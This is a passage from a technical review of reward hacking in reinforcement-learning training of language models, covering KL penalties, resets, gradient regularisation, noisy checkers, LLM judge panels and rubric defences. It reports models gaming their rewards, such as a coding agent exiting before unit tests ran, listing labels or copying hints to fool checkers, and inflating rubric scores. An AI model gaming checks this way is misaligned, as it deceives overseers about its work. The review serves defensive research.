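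After $k$ rounds, the policy is the same as a single run would produce with the original reference and a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the earlier example with a dull, a good and a faulty answer, one round at $\beta = 2$ produces the faulty answer 1.7 per cent of the time. A second round raises this to 21 per cent, and two more raise it to 98 per cent.

Two older methods also involve resets. Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced in 2023, moves the policy back instead of moving the reference forward. It periodically replaces the policy with a running average of its recent weights, then restarts that average from the initial model. Trust-region DPO updates the reference during DPO training, where this seems to help little. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, who wrote the gradient-regularisation paper, tested it on four models and found that it changed the win rate by between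 −1.4 and +1.8 percentage points.

If the reference follows the policy too closely, the policy can gradually drift despite the KL penalty. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, describe this problem in image generators, where it can amplify reward hacking. They kept a moving reference for learning from the reward but added a second KL penalty towards the original pretrained model. They also adapted the strength of this second penalty to the reward, so that the policy could learn quickly at first and had less freedom to exploit the reward later.

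### Why resets can do better than a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets do more than weaken the penalty, which a developer could also do by lowering $\beta$. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model providing the gold score. The table gives each policy's win rate against the reference summaries, according to the gold model.

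| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 points. For the smaller Pythia model, the researchers also tried a range of weaker penalties with a fixed reference, but none matched the gold score achieved with resets. This is consistent with the algebra, which describes the optimum but not how training reaches it.

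The researchers think that the path matters because many exploitable errors are sharp peaks in the proxy. A judge might give a wrong answer a high score only in one particular layout, so that a slight change to the layout loses the score. If true quality varies gradually between similar responses, a large gap between their proxy scores must be an error. Suppose the true scores of two similar responses differ by at most 0.5 points, but their proxy scores differ by more than 3. The true win rate of the higher-scoring response is then at most 62 per cent, while the proxy predicts at least 95 per cent. By Pinsker's inequality, the proxy's expected loss on that pair is at least 0.22 above the lowest possible.

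Measurements during training fitted this account. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, random changes to the policy's weights reduced the reward less, and the proxy predicted the gold model's preferences better. Each new round therefore began where the proxy was more accurate. The three quantities changed together, but that alone does not show that flatness made the proxy more accurate.

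Resets take many training steps, so the researchers also penalised steep gradients directly. Gradient regularisation maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength. At the same distance from its top, a peak with 100 times the curvature has a gradient 100 times as large and a penalty 10,000 times as large. Computing the gradient of this penalty exactly would be expensive. The researchers approximate it by taking a small step of size $\varepsilon$ along the gradient, computing the gradient again, and dividing the difference by $\varepsilon$. In one set-up this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

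The experiments compared the method against a KL penalty on general instructions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The instruction task used a reward model, while the mathematics task used either a checking program or an LLM judge that had the correct answer.

| Regulariser | Instructions, 3B, win rate | Maths, program, 0.5B | Maths, program, 1.5B | Maths, judge, 0.5B | Maths, judge, 1.5B |
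|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the checking program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one, which supports leaving it out. With a judge, the larger model fell from 37.5 per cent to 1.9 when the penalty was left out. Dropping the penalty can therefore suit one proxy and fail badly with another, even on the same problems.

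Gradient regularisation did best in every column, but on the instruction task it led the KL penalty by under 2 points for the two smaller models. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts on that task, so the evaluation could miss errors common to both. The theory also assumes a policy with continuous actions, which language models do not have. The researchers acknowledge that their method would not detect a broad, flat region of wrong scores and might even favour it. Such a region could arise, for example, if a reward model added a little for every extra sentence.

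They also found a problem when a checking program graded answers on MATH, a harder set of questions. Between training steps 250 and 1,000, an unregularised model's accuracy on the easiest fifth of questions rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent, while its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent. With gradient regularisation, both rose. The researchers count the unregularised result as a form of reward hacking, but uneven learning seems a better description because the program was not accepting wrong answers.

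### Random errors in checking programs

Incomplete tests can let wrong code pass, and a test that insists on one form of output can reject correct code. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how much of this error training can tolerate. Their measure is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. (This $J$ is unrelated to the average reward above.) When acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, $J$ is also the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers. If it is positive, GRPO makes correct answers more likely, however noisy the checker is. If it is negative, training makes the model worse.

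They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python and flipping the test results at random. The model solved about 13 per cent of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8 per cent with no added errors, 18.6 per cent at $J = 0.7$ and 13.4 per cent at $J = 0$, but only 0.2 per cent at $J = -0.1$. Their theory predicts that noise only slows training when $J$ is positive, and that accuracy eventually reaches the same level, but the runs were too short to confirm this.

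In the same theory, a KL penalty stops the policy from reaching either extreme but cannot change the direction of learning. The formula for the optimal policy gives a simple version of the result, since it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. If the reference is correct half the time, the optimal policy's accuracy is:

| $J$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
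| 0.3 | 57% | 95% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.1 | 48% | 27% | 0.005% |

A strong KL penalty limits the damage from a misleading checker, but it holds back learning from a useful one just as much. The numbers are only illustrative, because GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group. Rad and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their experiments, so they did not test this part of their analysis.

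### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

Random flips leave out the errors that matter most for reward hacking, because a policy can learn a trick that always passes but can't learn to exploit a random flip. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a coding agent in training had learned to end the program before the unit tests ran, which counted as success. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, cite a case from inductive reasoning, where models should infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often just listed each example's label, and the checker accepted this because it tested only the labels.

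Here $J$ can be misleading. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 10 per cent of the time and uses a trick 1 per cent of the time, and the checker accepts both but rejects everything else. At the start, $J$ is 0.99, but the trick gets the same reward as a correct answer, so the reward does not discourage it.

With such errors, a KL penalty cannot reduce the trick's share of accepted answers, although at the optimum it would stop that share from growing. The optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so it keeps the reference's ratio of ten correct answers to each trick at any $\beta$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a penalty, the objective depends only on average reward and has no connection to the base model. A policy that always used the trick would then score as well as one that was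 always right.

Moya and colleagues worked out when training without such protection favours the trick. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients that raise the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers respectively. If $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are errors, it grows whenever

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors over correct answers. This could happen when one trick works on every problem, while each correct solution needs its own reasoning. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ when the gradients are held fixed, so errors that are already common tend to become more common.

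In a simple simulation, the outcome depended on the initial value of $q$. When $q$ started at 0.1, accuracy improved along with the reward. At 0.5, accuracy fell from the start. At 0.3, it rose and then fell, so a fixed checker produced the pattern of over-optimisation.

The researchers then trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were correct. The model had first learned from a mixture of 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent copied hints and 40 per cent rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. If the starting policy matched its training mixture, the optimum under a KL penalty would have kept correct answers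 and copied hints about equally common. The task was built to be easy to hack, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't indicate how often it does in practice.

Moya and colleagues also proved that no method using only the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The checker could accept the same responses in two situations, even though the correct responses in each are errors in the other. Every reward, gradient and log would be identical, so any change to training that helps in one situation would do harm in the other. The proof covers both KL penalties and gradient regularisation. In the simulation, gradient regularisation let accepted errors become more common. This is compatible with its good results elsewhere, because the method depends on errors being sharp peaks, and errors can also be broad. The theorem rules out only a guarantee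 that holds in every possible case, and developers often have some idea of what cheating looks like, such as code that detects the test inputs.

The missing information has to come from outside the checker. Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers for true correctness and used the errors they found to adjust each update. The adjustment lowers the probability of those errors, but they first remove any part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate. If errors then become rarer while acceptance rises as before, correct answers must be replacing them. Auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy on the digit task to 97.2 per cent, and auditing a random quarter gave 95.2 per cent. Both figures depend on reliable audits, which are easy to get for digits but may not be for a large program.

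### What developers disclose

In March 2025, *DAPO* stated that OpenAI's post on o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 concealed key training details. DeepSeek's report now gives many of them. Besides the KL coefficient and the resets, it discloses that the clipping parameter in R1's first stage was 10, compared with the usual 0.2. A token's probability could therefore rise elevenfold before clipping removed its gradient, and there was no lower limit. The KL penalty and the clipping were thus both very loose restrictions on the policy's movement.

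DeepSeek was more careful when it trained R1 with reward models, which it used for helpfulness and safety. It built the helpfulness data so that chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, to keep the reward model from learning to prefer long answers. It also used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Limiting training in this way is early stopping, which Gao and colleagues had found equivalent to a KL penalty.

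A paper's published formula can include a KL penalty that had no effect in training. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, gives GRPO's objective with its KL term and explains how to estimate that term, but lists its coefficient as 0.0.

The KL coefficient is not a measure of how many wrong answers the checker accepted during training. For R1-Zero, the AIME scores are a partial check, since wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right number in a competition problem. There is no equally simple check for code that passes an incomplete set of tests.

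## Language models as judges: do the same defences carry over? (2024 onwards)

No program can check whether medical advice or an essay is good, so developers often use an LLM judge to provide the reward. The KL penalty needs no changes to work with a judge's score, but the methods for measuring disagreement and detecting unfamiliar outputs do. Most of the evidence on panels of judges comes from fixed sets of answers, none of them produced by a policy trained against those judges.

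### From verdict to reward

The simplest prompt asks the judge for a mark out of ten, which becomes the reward. A rubric instead lists separate criteria for each task, and the judge decides whether the response meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

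Here $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine has weights of 5 for the correct dose, 3 for the side effects, 2 for advice to ask a pharmacist and −5 for recommending a dangerous combination. A response that leaves out the side effects but gives the correct dose, advises asking a pharmacist and avoids the dangerous combination scores (5 + 2 + 5)/15 = 0.8.

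These scores are coarser than a reward model's. If a judge only passes or fails responses, and each of eight responses has a 0.9 probability of passing, all eight will pass 43 per cent of the time. When that happens, every advantage in GRPO is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. But a score that cannot exceed 1 rules out the heavy-tailed failure that Kwa and colleagues described.

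The score also depends on how developers word the prompt and the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of rubrics, written directly by a language model, that award full marks to poor responses. Judges can even accept nearly empty responses as correct, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) note in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*

Finally, a reward model is trained on a known set of comparisons, which shows where its scores are supported by data. A general-purpose judge is trained on a vast mixture of text that its developer rarely publishes, so there is no obvious dataset from which to measure a new output's distance.

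### The KL penalty

A KL penalty depends only on the policy's and the reference's token probabilities, so it works with any source of reward, but its coefficient has to suit the scale of the judge's scores. With ten equally weighted criteria, meeting one more raises the reward by 0.1. At the coefficient of 0.01 that Mahmoud and colleagues used, this multiplies a response's relative probability in the optimal policy by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This is only a rough guide because GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, but a coefficient that small would eventually allow very large changes to the policy.

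Ackermann and colleagues tested this defence while training models on mathematics, with an LLM judge supplying the reward. It kept the larger model from collapsing, but the judge had the correct answer to compare with, which a judge of open-ended writing lacks.

### Disagreement and the five-judge majority

Developers can measure disagreement by asking one judge the same question several times. This reveals verdicts that vary, but misses errors the judge repeats every time. Rewording the prompt can expose verdicts that depend on the phrasing, although they still come from the same model. Mahmoud and colleagues tested one such change on medical answers, grading each criterion in a separate call instead of all at once, and agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

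The members of a panel are more likely to make different mistakes if they are different models. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge across six datasets. The panel was also less biased towards its own members' outputs and cost less than a seventh as much.

As with reward models, shared mistakes limit how much a panel helps. Suppose five judges each give the wrong verdict on 20 per cent of responses. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

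$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.2^{\,j}\,0.8^{\,5-j} = 0.058.$$

Now suppose that some responses mislead all five judges, that the judges err independently on the rest, and that each judge's overall error rate is still 20 per cent. The last column gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges whose average score would be equally reliable. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$.

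| Responses that mislead every judge | Error rate, majority of five | Error rate, very large panel | Effective number of judges out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 0% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 11.0% | 10% | 1.8 |
| 15% | 15.2% | 15% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 20.0% | 20% | 1.0 |

In the second row, all five judges share about nine-tenths of the majority's mistakes. A policy trained against this panel would therefore get most of its undeserved reward from responses that mislead all five. As the policy learned to produce more such responses, the panel's error rate would rise above the figure in the table.

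A stricter voting rule does not solve this. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studied panels that accept a database query only if every judge approves it. Under this rule, the five judges above would accept 0.03 per cent of bad answers if their errors were independent, but they would reject 67 per cent of good ones. If 15 per cent of responses misled all five, they would accept 15 per cent of bad answers and still reject 37 per cent of good ones.

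### How often models make the same mistake

Different language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm (71 models), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On the HuggingFace leaderboard (349 models), the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These percentages cannot be used directly in the calculation above, because they leave out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong.

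In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They measured similarity as how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would, as a share of the largest possible excess. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 per cent against 51). A policy trained against a judge from its own model family may therefore start with an inflated score.

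Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimated that a panel of 32 judges was worth only about two independent votes on three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The second row of the table would give a panel of 32 an effective size of 2.2, which is close to their estimate. However, people often disagree on these tasks, and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers that differ from the official label.

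Swapping in weaker but less redundant judges can improve a panel made up of the most accurate ones. Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two members in this way, in panels of five and seven, raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and increased diversity.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a panel's own scores, like those of a reward-model ensemble, cannot reveal an error that all its members share.

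They also calculated how far a panel's average score can overstate the quality of the best-scoring of $K$ responses. If each judge's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the effective number of judges is $k_{\text{eff}}$, the expected overstatement is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log K}{k_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

For the best of 1,000 responses, the limit is $3.7\sigma$ with one judge and $0.7\sigma$ with 32 independent judges. If the 32 judges are worth only 2.2 independent votes, the limit is $2.5\sigma$.

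The measurements by Verga, Kim, Goel and Li all used fixed answers, so they show how reliable a panel is before a policy starts to exploit it.

### Training against a stronger judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a better judge reduces reward hacking during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B scoring its answers against rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but provided none of the reward. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. Judges drawn from the panel also compared answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric, and rated their overall quality from 1 to 7.

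| Field and training judge | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21% throughout | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28% throughout | −0.31 |

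With the stronger judge, the policy exploited judging errors considerably less. Results on a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, support this. The policy's score peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but ended at 0.316 with GPT-OSS-120B. The two judges made similar kinds of mistake in similar proportions, such as crediting a criterion when the response met only part of it, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. A panel of the two might therefore have helped less than their separate origins suggest.

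Better judging did not correct the rubric, which rewarded additions too heavily. About 90 per cent of its weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9 per cent to avoiding errors and other faults. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78 per cent when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, and nearly three times as long as before training. A disagreement penalty would probably miss this problem, because every judge on a panel would apply the same rubric.

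All four runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01, so hacking occurred despite the penalty. Since the researchers never varied the coefficient, the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented it. They also ran each configuration only once.

Human experts checked the judges by labelling about 3,200 verdicts in each field on answers from older GPT-4 models, but they did not grade the trained policies' answers. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel members. This fairly small difference on fixed answers accompanied a large difference in training.

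### Leaving out criteria at random

A defence that takes less compute is to change the rubric at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed some criteria before calculating each reward, dropping the same ones for all responses to a prompt so that their scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only when that criterion is present. The authors call this an implicit ensemble, but a single judge still gives all the verdicts, so its mistakes remain.

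Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as a held-out judge on new questions. For the largest model, Claude's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then, every answer ran to the length limit, a sign of trouble that can be seen without a judge.

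The table gives Claude's scores for the largest model with the full rubric and with about half the criteria removed at each step.

| Questions | Peak, full rubric | Peak, dropout | Average over steps 400–600, full rubric | Average over steps 400–600, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak, so a developer who knew when to stop training would have gained little from it. The medical result is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues repeated one medical dropout run, with the 4-billion-parameter model. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance, but it also comes from single runs. The paper doesn't report a KL coefficient, so we can't tell from their results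 how dropout compares with a KL penalty or combines with one.

### Choosing a baseline for unfamiliar responses

Without a preference dataset, developers could measure distance from the reference policy's responses, as Miao and colleagues did, but that does not show where the judge is reliable. Answers on which people have checked the judge's decisions would be a better baseline. If the judge's developer does not provide access to its internal features, a separate model would have to supply the features used to measure distance. The baseline would also need updating as the policy's answers change. In the medical run against GPT-4o-mini, the policy's answers became four times as long, and the experts' labels on GPT-4 answers provide little evidence of how well judges grade such answers.

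Mahmoud and colleagues monitored training against a different baseline, the policy's own behaviour when it can see the rubric. They sampled responses with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less likely each token became without it. The average difference in log-probability estimates a per-token KL divergence, which shrinks as the policy learns to respond without the rubric as it would with it.

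With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising almost to the end. But the researchers located these points after the runs had finished and did not use the gap to control training. The gap also cannot be used to detect a flawed rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it kept shrinking even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

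Testing a judge without training a policy against it can miss flaws that the policy would exploit. Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems against several judges, without a KL penalty. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 98 per cent accuracy on fixed answers in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93 per cent accuracy in only one.

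The best predictor of which flaw a policy would exploit first was the rate at which the starting policy produced the flaw multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. A flaw that appears in 1 per cent of responses and is accepted 30 per cent of the time is rewarded about 33 times as often as one that appears in 0.01 per cent and is accepted 90 per cent of the time. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right flaw in only six. The researchers had taught the starting policies to produce these flaws, and policies without that training exploited none within 300 steps.

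Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern after adding known biases to a judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge and added a bonus to the reward for a feature such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the reward with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. Hacking started later when the feature rarely accompanied good answers early in training. In the medical setting, it began at step 68 for the feature that accompanied good answers most often and at step 460 for the one that did so least often. A short trial run could therefore make a biased judge look safe.
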